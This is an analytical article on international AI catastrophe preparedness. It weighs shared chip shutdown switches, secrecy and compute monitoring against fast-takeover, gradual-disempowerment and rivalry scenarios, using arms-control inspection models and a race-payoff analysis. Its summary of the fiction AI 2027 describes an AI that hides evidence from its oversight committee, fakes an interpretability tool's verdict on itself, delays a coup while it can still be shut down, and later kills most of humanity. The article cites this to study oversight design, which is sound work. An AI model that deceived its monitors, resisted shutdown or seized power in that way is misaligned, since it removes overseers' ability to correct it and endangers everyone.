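# When preparing for one AI catastrophe makes another worse: conflicts between international shutdown, secrecy and monitoring powers

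## Three catastrophe scenarios and the powers each one calls for

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that states prepare together for an AI catastrophe. Their proposals include shared means of shutting down dangerous systems, rules on which information to keep secret, and joint monitoring of the computers AI depends on. But a power that protects people against one kind of catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a switch that lets governments stop a runaway AI system might also let one government cripple another's industry or army.

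Three scenarios recur in the literature. In a fast takeover, an AI system seizes decisive power within hours to months, leaving little time to respond. In a gradual loss of control, people and institutions lose influence to AI systems over years, with no single event that raises the alarm. In a multipolar conflict, several states or groups with powerful AI harm each other, or the world, through rivalry. None of these catastrophes has happened, and the case for each rests mainly on argument and fictional accounts of how it might unfold.

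### Fast takeover

*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an AI takeover in detail. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-5, a system that serves goals its makers never intended. A committee overseeing the company could order a stop, but Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages, works out what evidence would make the committee do so, and ensures that none appears. It also builds a tool for inspecting the inner workings of AI systems that gives correct results in every test but falsely reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. China, three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2030 a successor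 system kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

States facing such a system would need to detect the danger and stop the system quickly. In one ending, Agent-5 puts off an open coup in 2027 because people could still shut it down, so the ability to shut it down restrains it for as long as that ability lasts. In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. The company then locks the shared memory that half a million copies of an earlier system, Agent-4, use to coordinate, and researchers begin to uncover its lies. A committee of ten is enough to make that decision, but it is also small enough for one system to deceive, as happens in the first ending.

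How quickly governments would have to act depends on how fast the AI improves itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' legal duty to regulate AI, gives a range of minutes to months for a fast rise to superhuman ability. Governments might have time for a summit if the rise took weeks, but not if it took hours. Planners who take the short end of the range seriously therefore need officials with authority to act before anyone negotiates.

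The short end is open to doubt. According to the same study, improvement may bring diminishing returns and stall. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a formal model of discovery to argue that where the remaining problems are easy, even an agent that tries things at random soon finds the answers, and superior intelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8. A large advantage appears only where there are many possible answers and test results are noisy, which in the physical world means slow experiments. The model allows an exception for digital work, where testing is quick and there are few bottlenecks. But Agent-5 wins its position through software, access and persuasion, and the robots come later. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a slower conquest of the physical world than to expect a long period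 in which a shutdown would still work.

### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which no AI system needs to misbehave. It starts with an ordinary purchase, such as a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply the coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers.

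Firms then begin to replace workers with AI, and those that hold back lose business to competitors. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the state comes to rely on taxes from AI profits. It needs its citizens less, so it can ignore them more easily, as governments that live on oil revenue can. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army, leaving fewer officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Surveillance lets the government stop protests before they form. Elections continue and output grows, so the usual statistics look good.

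Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies would struggle to correct this drift because a remedy in one area can weaken another. If the state hands out AI wealth to people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it, which gives it leverage over them. A government that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI gains power over what they hear.

Because no single event would trigger an alarm, the warning has to come from trends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of economic output that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. These figures are of little use unless someone collects them the same way for years. They also need to be public, because the state may itself be drifting, and officials who may gain from the drift should not be the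 only people able to see the records. Monitoring also has to be international, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that do not.

A shutdown would have little to target in this scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the harm to many actors with no defining event, and finds much of the remedy in how societies absorb AI and meet people's material needs. The evidence for the scenario is thin so far. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible chain of mechanisms, but they concede that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process and expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts rest on the assumption, stated or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress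 stalled, the erosion of human influence would probably slow, although firms could keep replacing people with the systems they already had.

### Multipolar conflict

AI systems that obey their owners perfectly can still cause a disaster if the owners are rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. War fits this definition, and so does a race in which every country weakens its safety rules to keep up.

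Their military example is a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations. All five of the commercially available language models they tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were open to them, and arms races developed from neutral starting conditions. This is modest evidence, since the models are now old and the nations were imaginary. Hammond and colleagues also point out that a robust AI adviser might make fewer errors of judgement than a human leader under stress.

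Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how such a conflict might start between the United States and China. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war. An undetected cyberattack may have compromised one of them. Each may also fear that the other's AI will soon find its submarines or block its missiles. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligent system, but reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack.

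Rivals therefore need restraint from each other, and assurance that the restraint is real. Uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make binding promises are two widely recognised causes of war. Verification, meaning checks by inspection, technical means or intelligence that a party is keeping an agreement, addresses both. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving methods, which prove one fact about a computation without revealing the rest, among the promising remedies. The arrangement must also avoid giving one side an advantage, such as better information or a switch that the other lacks.

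### One scenario can lead into another

The stories overlap. Agent-5 entrenches itself partly by becoming an adviser that officials cannot bear to lose, which resembles a fast version of gradual loss of control. It then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs persuade Beijing of the same about America. The arms race ends in an internationally monitored peace deal that the AIs have secretly written for their own benefit. A later variation, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind it, so takeover and rivalry develop together.

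The slow erosion of a society can also end in sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an imagined 2040 in which automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and false content has made public debate almost impossible. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments increase it further. Each disruption leaves society weaker, until an event it could once have withstood causes it to collapse.

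A government that sees a booming AI economy, growing dependence on AI advice and tension with a rival cannot tell which of these scenarios is unfolding. Any power it builds for one scenario will still exist if a different one occurs.

### Why control usually starts with compute

Most proposals for joint action rely on AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let the chips work as one machine. In a training run, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the billions of internal numbers, or weights, that determine how a model behaves. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. The computing power used for both is called compute.

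Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of the machine in FLOPS, or operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size would complete a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters run more slowly, but a monitor might still have little time between the start of a large run and its end.

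Regulators focus on compute because they can measure it before a dangerous system exists. Developers cannot train a leading model without it, and the amount used for the top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. Chips are also expensive and hard to make, whereas an algorithm can be stored in a file or memorized. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They put the price of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 and note that frontier development takes thousands of chips from a concentrated supply chain.

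A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Training compute also reveals little about gradual loss of control, which depends on what firms and governments hand over to finished models.

### Three powers and three conflicts

Between them, the three scenarios call for three powers. Shutdown power is the ability of one or more parties to halt AI computing, including computing that belongs to others. Secrecy power is the ability to keep information from the public, from rivals, or from an AI system itself. Monitoring power is the ability to see who has compute and what they do with it.

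| Power | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Helps: ends the danger while people still control the machines | Helps little, as no moment calls for it; harms if it gives its holders lasting power over everyone else | Helps if rivals hold it jointly; harms if one side can switch off the other |
| Conceal | Helps: hides countermeasures from the AI system; harms if it excludes people who would notice deception | Harms: hides slow trends and shields officials from criticism | Helps by protecting military secrets; harms by hiding breaches and feeding suspicion |
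| Monitor | Helps: gives early warning, unless the system deceives the monitors | Helps if the public can read the results; harms if the state turns it on citizens | Helps by proving restraint; harms if it gives a rival secrets or targets |

Three conflicts follow from the table:

- A switch fast enough to stop a runaway AI system is also a weapon that its holder could use against a rival.
- Secrecy that helps a few officials through an emergency deprives the public of the record it needs to notice a slow loss of control.
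- Monitoring close enough to warn of a takeover or to prove restraint can become surveillance of citizens and espionage against states.

Comparing whole strategies supports the same conclusion. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four strategies on the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of a harmful regime, and none was low on all four. They rated their preferred strategy, building the means to halt AI development and eventually using them, as low risk on three and moderate on lock-in. They rated an American national project to win the race as low risk on misuse and high on the other three. These ratings are judgements by two researchers who favour a halt. They also treat loss of control as a single risk, whereas the table above suggests that its fast and gradual forms call for different powers.

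### True conflicts and conflicts of design

A conflict is real when the same power cannot serve both scenarios, no matter who holds it or how narrowly its designers limit it. Many apparent conflicts are about timing, scope or who holds the power, and a better design might remove them.

Secrecy can be limited in time. Officials could keep an emergency secret for the days it takes to contain an AI system, then publish a full record. A few days of silence would have little effect on a process that takes years. Monitoring can be limited in scope, since inspectors can count chips in large data centres without reading what people type into chatbots. With shutdown, much depends on who controls the switch. One that works only when several governments agree threatens each of them less than one that a single government controls.

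These solutions have weak points. The officials who decide when an emergency is over may be the ones who benefit from secrecy. As algorithms improve, inspectors must check smaller and smaller clusters to catch the same abilities, so a narrow scheme can spread towards ordinary users. A single policy may also have to serve conflicting purposes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher note that, under MAIM, security must keep terrorists out of an AI project while letting rival states see in and interfere.

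The hardest question is how widely to share control of a shutdown switch, because each additional party that must approve its use makes abuse less likely but delay more likely. Good design may resolve this conflict if a takeover would need months, since governments would have time to consult. If it would need only minutes, they could not consult and still act in time, so the conflict would be unavoidable.

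## Secrecy against transparency: what the formal models and arguments say

Governments that share control of a shutdown switch will each want to know whether the others have kept some machines beyond the switch's reach. The same problem arises under a halt, an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI. Both arrangements need inspections, which creates the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that would help someone attack the inspected state.

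*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem formally. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output, although rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it. They ask why states so often refuse inspection.

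### A minimum and a maximum level of inspection

The model has two states with a dispute to settle. One might arm in secret, and the other wants to know if it does. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both can arm.)

In each round, the inspecting state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step against its rival, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or an invasion. The inspected state chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still start a secret weapons programme, which costs money and has some chance of success in each round. If the programme succeeds, this becomes public at once, because the newly armed state gains by demanding better terms. Until then, the rival may detect the programme, and inspectors make detection more likely.

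Without an agreement, the inspected state arms, and its rival may respond with an arms race or a war that costs both of them. Under an agreement, the inspecting state makes more generous offers for as long as it finds no cheating. Such an agreement lasts only if inspection meets two requirements:

- Transparency: the chance of detection must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- Security: inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement.

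If transparency requires more inspection than security allows, no agreement will hold, even though both states would prefer one.

The underlying obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot make a binding promise to ignore what its inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a workable agreement would always exist, however tempting the weapon and even with imperfect inspection.

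### A worked example

The inspection level is the chance of catching a secret programme in a single round, so 0.6 means a 60% chance. In the invented figures below, the minimum is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.4. For simplicity, the figures leave out the lower weight that states give to later gains and hold the punishment for cheating constant across inspection levels.

Everything in dispute is worth 100. A war would leave the inspecting state with 80 and the inspected state with 10, and destroy the remaining 10. Peace therefore saves 10, which is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. A secret programme costs 0.6 per round and has a 10% chance of success. Success would raise the inspected state's position from 10 to 80.

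The minimum inspection level that deters cheating is 0.6. Cheating for one round is worth 0.1 × 70 − 0.6 = 6.4. The cheater loses the reward of 10 if the programme succeeds, since everyone then sees it, or if it fails and inspectors catch it. At inspection level *t*, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9*t*. At 0.6 that chance is 0.64, so the expected loss is 6.4, which equals the gain. At any lower level, the gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss.

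The maximum level of inspection depends on what each state could get by leaving the agreement. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 = 16.4. The inspecting state could attack, using what its inspectors have learned. Suppose an attack is worth 80 + 9*t*, where *t* is the level of inspection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At *t* = 0.4 an attack is worth 83.6, and the two states' alternatives add up to exactly 100. Above 0.4 they add up to more than 100, so no division of the 100 will keep both states in the agreement.

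Inspection would have to be above 0.6 to deter cheating and below 0.4 to be safe, so no agreement is possible. Suppose engineers find a method that catches cheating just as well but reveals less to an attacker, so that complete inspection adds about 5 to the value of an attack instead of 9. The maximum safe level then rises to 0.7, and any level between 0.6 and 0.7 supports an agreement, even though the states trust each other no more than before and the weapon is just as tempting.

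Something like this happened in the 1980s, when the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. In later talks it proposed a sensor at one production site that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. According to Coe and Vaynman, this change, together with the Soviet conclusion that inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken it, made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Privacy-preserving verification similarly aims to show whether AI developers are complying with an agreement without revealing their other secrets.

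The example also shows that inspection could fail to deter cheating if arming is fast. If the chance of success in each round doubles to 20%, cheating is worth 0.2 × 70 − 0.6 = 13.4. The cheater has only 10 to lose, so even certain detection would not deter it. Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that rounds are short, so the other side can react before the cheater has armed much. This is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build. For AI, it holds if a secret project needs many months to produce a dangerous system, but not if it can go from harmless to decisive in days.

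Coe and Vaynman examine the arms talks between the world wars, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons, in which inspections threatened the Iraqi regime's safety. The arms races in these settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are good evidence that the tradeoff can block an agreement, but weaker evidence of how often it is the deciding factor, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to test the theory and domestic politics also played a part in each.

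### Technologies whose civil and military uses look alike

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When the two look alike, inspectors must look more closely to catch a violation, which raises the minimum level of inspection needed. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use the technology. When use is widespread, an inspector who checks one use also sees many others, which lowers the maximum level of inspection a state can safely allow.

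Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by how easy they are to recognise and how widely they are used, then compared the results with the record of agreements. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Warships are easy to recognise but widely used, so states limited them while relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. Nuclear plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, but inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so states accepted close inspection. Cyber weapons and modern spacecraft are both hard to recognise and widely used, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone because almost every attempt at control there has failed.

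Space technology is their best evidence because it moved into the dead zone over time. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell scientific satellites from military ones with some confidence. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it, and satellites served both armies and businesses. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Poor relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain these failures, since they agreed to detailed missile inspections in 1987.

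Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and the same methods will be used in weapons, factories and offices. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by agreeing not to use AI in certain ways. Other states could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for many military uses, but such agreements offer little protection against a fast takeover.

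*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this analysis for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A project to build superintelligence would currently need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so inspecting such a project would reveal little about the rest of the economy. States could expose even less by keeping training centres separate from the computers their armies use. The paper adds that a race would be so dangerous that states should accept the loss of some secrets to avoid it.

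The worked example supports their reasoning about stakes. If a war would destroy 20 instead of 10, leaving the inspecting state with 75 and the inspected state with 5, the minimum level of inspection falls to about 0.27, because a cheater has more to lose. The maximum disappears, because even with complete inspection an attack is worth only 84 and the inspected state's alternative only 11.9, for a total of 95.9, which is below 100. Higher stakes help only if the governments believe the danger is that great.

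The disagreement is mostly about what states are trying to limit. Large training projects may be visible enough for the approach in *The Manhattan Trap* to work, though Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make them harder to spot. But gradual loss of control comes from ordinary AI systems in offices, courts and police forces, where Vaynman and Volpe expect inspection by rivals to fail.

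### How sure each state must be of the other

Inspection is worth its risks because it provides assurance, and a simple race shows how much assurance a state might need. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the order is somewhere between the two.

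Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side does best by racing if its rival races and holding back if its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion and call the race a trust dilemma.

Carlsmith gives the risks but no values for the outcomes. For illustration, let extinction be worth 0, a world order shaped by your own country 1, one shaped by the rival 0.2, and a shared order 0.6. If both countries rush, assume that each has an even chance of being first. Your country's expected results are then:

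| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29 |

Restraint is slightly better than rushing if the rival holds back (0.54 against 0.50), but much worse if the rival rushes (0.08 against 0.29). If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 0.54*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) and rushing is worth 0.50*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 0.84, so each country should hold back only if it is at least 84% sure that the other will.

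Few governments are that sure of a rival's plans, so in this example two countries that both prefer restraint would probably race. Early detection lowers the confidence they need. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of discovering a secret rush in time for the other country to join the race on equal terms. The cheater then gains less and the honest country loses less, so the confidence required falls from 84% to 0.84 × (1 − 0.6), or about 34%. Late detection does not have this effect, because the honest country can no longer catch up.

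The threshold also depends heavily on how much the two countries value a shared order. If it is worth 0.7 instead of 0.6, each needs to be only about 62% sure that the other will hold back. If it is worth 0.5, mutual restraint yields 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing ahead of a restrained rival, and the race becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs that favor restraint much more: 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice once a state is more than about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That follows from their assumptions, but the gap between the 11% and 84% thresholds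 shows how much the result depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

Carlsmith also warns that a government that does not believe in the risk of extinction may rush AI development whatever its rival does. Better inspection cannot solve this problem, because such a government would not want an agreement in the first place. It would first have to be persuaded that the risk is real.

### The approval problem

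An agreement to stop training more capable AI systems is easier to inspect than an agreement about when to start again. During a halt, inspectors need to confirm only that nobody is training such a system, but to approve a new one they must judge whether the developer's methods are safe, which usually means examining those methods.

Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next AI system without exposing its methods to competitors. The company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, to officials who do not compete with it and must keep its secrets. Carlsmith compares this with aviation, where officials certify aircraft without building any. Between rival states, he sees no obviously neutral body to fill this role. If the United States led the field and submitted its safety case to an international panel, it would have to assume that some of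 the panel's staff worked for China. Seeking approval would therefore expose its methods to its rivals.

The leak would also weaken the halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, though AI that helps with research might speed it up again. Each method that leaked from the approval panel would help hidden projects catch up sooner.

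Carlsmith considers several ways out and finds a difficulty in each. States could share all their methods, but the leading state would lose its advantage. They could agree to stop with no procedure for restarting, but that would delay the benefits of safe AI, and he doubts that states would adopt such an agreement or keep to it for decades. They could look for more neutral reviewers, or use AI tools to check a safety case and report only the verdict. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third-party monitor works only if both sides trust it to report violations and to keep out the other side's spies. A state would need even more trust in a body that held the designs of its most valuable technology.

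### Secrecy in an emergency, openness in a slow decline

So far the tradeoff has been about what rival states show each other. Governments also have to decide what to tell the public, and the two scenarios in which people lose control of AI favor opposite choices.

In an emergency, hostile readers may act on a disclosure before anyone else can use it. If officials announce how they plan to cut off a dangerous AI system, the system may read the announcement and prepare, much as Agent-5 in the fictional *AI 2027* reads its makers' internal messages. If they disclose the flaw that let the system escape, a rival government or criminal group may exploit the same flaw elsewhere before anyone repairs it.

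States have long hidden weaknesses for this reason. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman report that ministers opposed inspections partly because France would have seen how little Britain could do to honour its promise of help against Germany. The secret protected Britain from its enemies, but it also left France relying on a promise Britain might not have been able to keep.

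Openness is important in a slow decline because the warning signs are ambiguous. A growing share of decisions made by AI may be a harmless convenience, or it may mean that people are losing the ability to change course. Officials, firms and the public will interpret the figures differently, and they can debate them only if they can all see them. Publishing most of these figures would do a state little harm, since knowing the share of company decisions made by AI would not help an attacker much. Information about AI's role in the army and police is the exception, because citizens need to see it but a rival could use it to choose which systems to attack.

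In a 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that training artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. Only a few insiders could check whether the system was safe, so errors that outside experts might catch could go unnoticed. Those insiders would also gain enormous power without the public's knowledge. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a race would push a government to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. The small group in control would then have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country, making a coup far more likely, so even a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

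Publishing the details of a powerful system can help rivals copy it, but Katzke and Futerman argue that secrecy is a poor defence because projects of this size are hard to hide. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A rival whose spies get in keeps pace, while one whose spies are kept out may fear defeat and attack the project before it succeeds. This argument is strongest against hiding a project's existence. It gives much less reason to publish a system's design, and outsiders could judge a good deal about its safety from test results and incident reports alone.

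### Which conflicts time can resolve

Whether delaying disclosure resolves a conflict depends on how long the secret stays dangerous and how soon other people need it. Officials could safely publish the plan for containing a rogue system after the emergency, and a security flaw once engineers have repaired it. Some inspections also become safer with a time limit. Vaynman and Volpe note that highly intrusive inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period and the two sides went back to relying on their own intelligence, which limited what each could learn about the other's bases. Time limits suit agreements that become easy to monitor once states have destroyed the banned weapons, but they suit AI less well because a state could start a new training project after the inspectors had left.

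Figures on AI in the security forces call for something between secrecy and full disclosure. A government could publish national totals a year late. An attacker would learn little about any one system from them, but they would still show a trend that takes a decade to develop.

Secrecy and transparency conflict over compliance during a halt wherever the minimum inspection needed to detect cheating exceeds the maximum that states can accept. Each state needs to know promptly whether its rival is cheating, because a report published two years later would arrive after a hidden project had won the race. Only a better method of inspection, or a shared belief that a race would be far more dangerous, can bring the minimum below the maximum.

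The conflict is even harder to resolve when new systems need approval, because rivals must examine the leader's methods just when those methods are most valuable. Secret development raises the same difficulty, since outside experts can prevent a dangerous training run only if they learn about it before it starts. The best chance of solving both problems is to limit what reviewers see, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers can judge a system's safety without seeing how it works.

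## Shutdown powers: who holds the key, and what a rival could do with it

Inspectors can warn governments that an AI project is dangerous, but they cannot stop it. If the project belongs to a state, its rivals can ask that state to stop, attack the data centre, or use a shutdown switch that all the states involved accepted beforehand. A shared switch could end a dangerous training run without a war, but whether states would accept one depends largely on how many of them must agree to use it.

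Aarne and Petrie (2025) work through the design of such a switch in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing and could prove compliance with agreed rules or enforce them. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could come fairly quickly, but that existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for rival states to rely on for long.

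### Ways to stop the machines

Most of the methods rely on digital signatures. A key-holder signs a message with a secret number, called a private key. Only the owner of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. The factory would install the participating governments' public keys in each secure processor, and the chip would obey only messages with the right signatures.

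An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip needs to keep running and that expires unless renewed. A government that withholds the renewal can stop the chip remotely. Because each licence covers a single device, whoever holds the signing key can also stop only the chips of one company or laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the idea to disabling a stolen phone. It proposes licences mainly as a way to make smuggled chips useless, with the compute provider issuing them. But a provider that holds the only key could also shut down a legitimate customer's chips.

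A signed update would change the rules on every chip at once. Each chip would carry rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks, and would accept new ones only with the required signatures. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chip would then lock or fall back on stricter rules. Governments could therefore stop training by signing a ban or by letting the current rules expire.

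A chip with a location lock exchanges signals with landmark servers and uses the delay to estimate its distance from them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip that cannot confirm it is near an authorised server stops working. Whoever runs the servers can shut down a region but cannot single out one user within it.

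Governments can also close a data centre by cutting its power or network connection. This works on hardware already in use, whereas the other methods work only on chips built or updated to support them. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip supported one of those methods, older chips would still provide half of all compute after one year and an eighth after three. Only the host government can cut these connections peacefully, so a rival would find this method hard to abuse, but it is no use if the host government refuses to act.

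How quickly governments can stop chips by refusing to renew a licence depends on how long the licence lasts. If a danger is equally likely to arise at any time during a three-month licence, they will wait 45 days on average for the chips to stop. At full speed, a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOPS could finish more than thirty training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A daily licence cuts the average wait to 12 hours. Governments could also send a signed order that takes effect at once, but a chip without a network connection would never receive it. An expiring licence would still stop that chip, because it lapses without any message being sent.

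States would also have to trust the design, since a hidden flaw could give one of them sole control of a shared switch. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a similar suspicion lay behind China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia. One solution is a joint design in which every engineer has to justify each choice to the other side. Another is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use its own processor to break the rules in secret, but either might still be able to stop the machines by making its processor give a different output.

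### Permission to run and permission to stop

With an expiring licence, governments vote on whether the chips keep running, not on whether they stop. The quorum is the number of key-holders who must agree before a joint power can be used, and the quorum for renewal also determines how many refusals it takes to stop the chips. In general, if renewal takes *r* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *r* + 1 refusals stop the chips. With three key-holders, the possibilities are:

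| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Refusals that stop them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One | Any one party can stop everyone |
| Two | Two | Any two parties can coerce the third |
| One | Three | Any one party can block a stop |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to license an individual device. The states could then disable a user's chips only if all of them refused to sign. This protects users well against abuse, but it also lets a state that profits from a dangerous project keep the project running by itself.

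In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, changing the rules that apply to all chips would need the signature of every approver in a small group of major states or blocs. Prolonging the current rules would need only some of the signatures, such as a majority. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

Unanimity makes it hard for one group to write rules for its own political advantage, but it also lets the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. The more governments that must agree, the more likely one of them is to have little worry about AI, and the longer agreement takes. This is a serious drawback if a new danger calls for a stricter rule within days.

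The main alternative is a weighted vote. If there are ten votes and a new rule needs seven, a state needs four votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie subtract the number required from the total, which gives three, one vote too few.) If a state lacked a blocking share, the others could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that state, or pressure a leading developer until it shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They add that some people might welcome a majority's power over a single state as a safeguard against one state becoming dominant.

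### The hostage problem

If the rules expire regularly and every approver must sign each renewal, all the chips will lock when the current rules run out if talks fail. A government that depends less on AI than the others can withstand a shutdown for longer, so it could demand concessions on trade or territory in return for its signature.

The danger is greatest when a government has found a way around the mechanism on its own chips and no longer needs renewals. If it refuses to sign them, its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running. It could also veto new rules that would fix the flaw. Aarne and Petrie warn that the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could lead important states to reject an agreement with automatic enforcement.

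If any single approver could extend the current rules, no government could hold another's chips hostage, because each could keep its own running. But a state could then accept a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its machines. Requiring a majority makes this harder, though with three approvers, two could make demands of the third.

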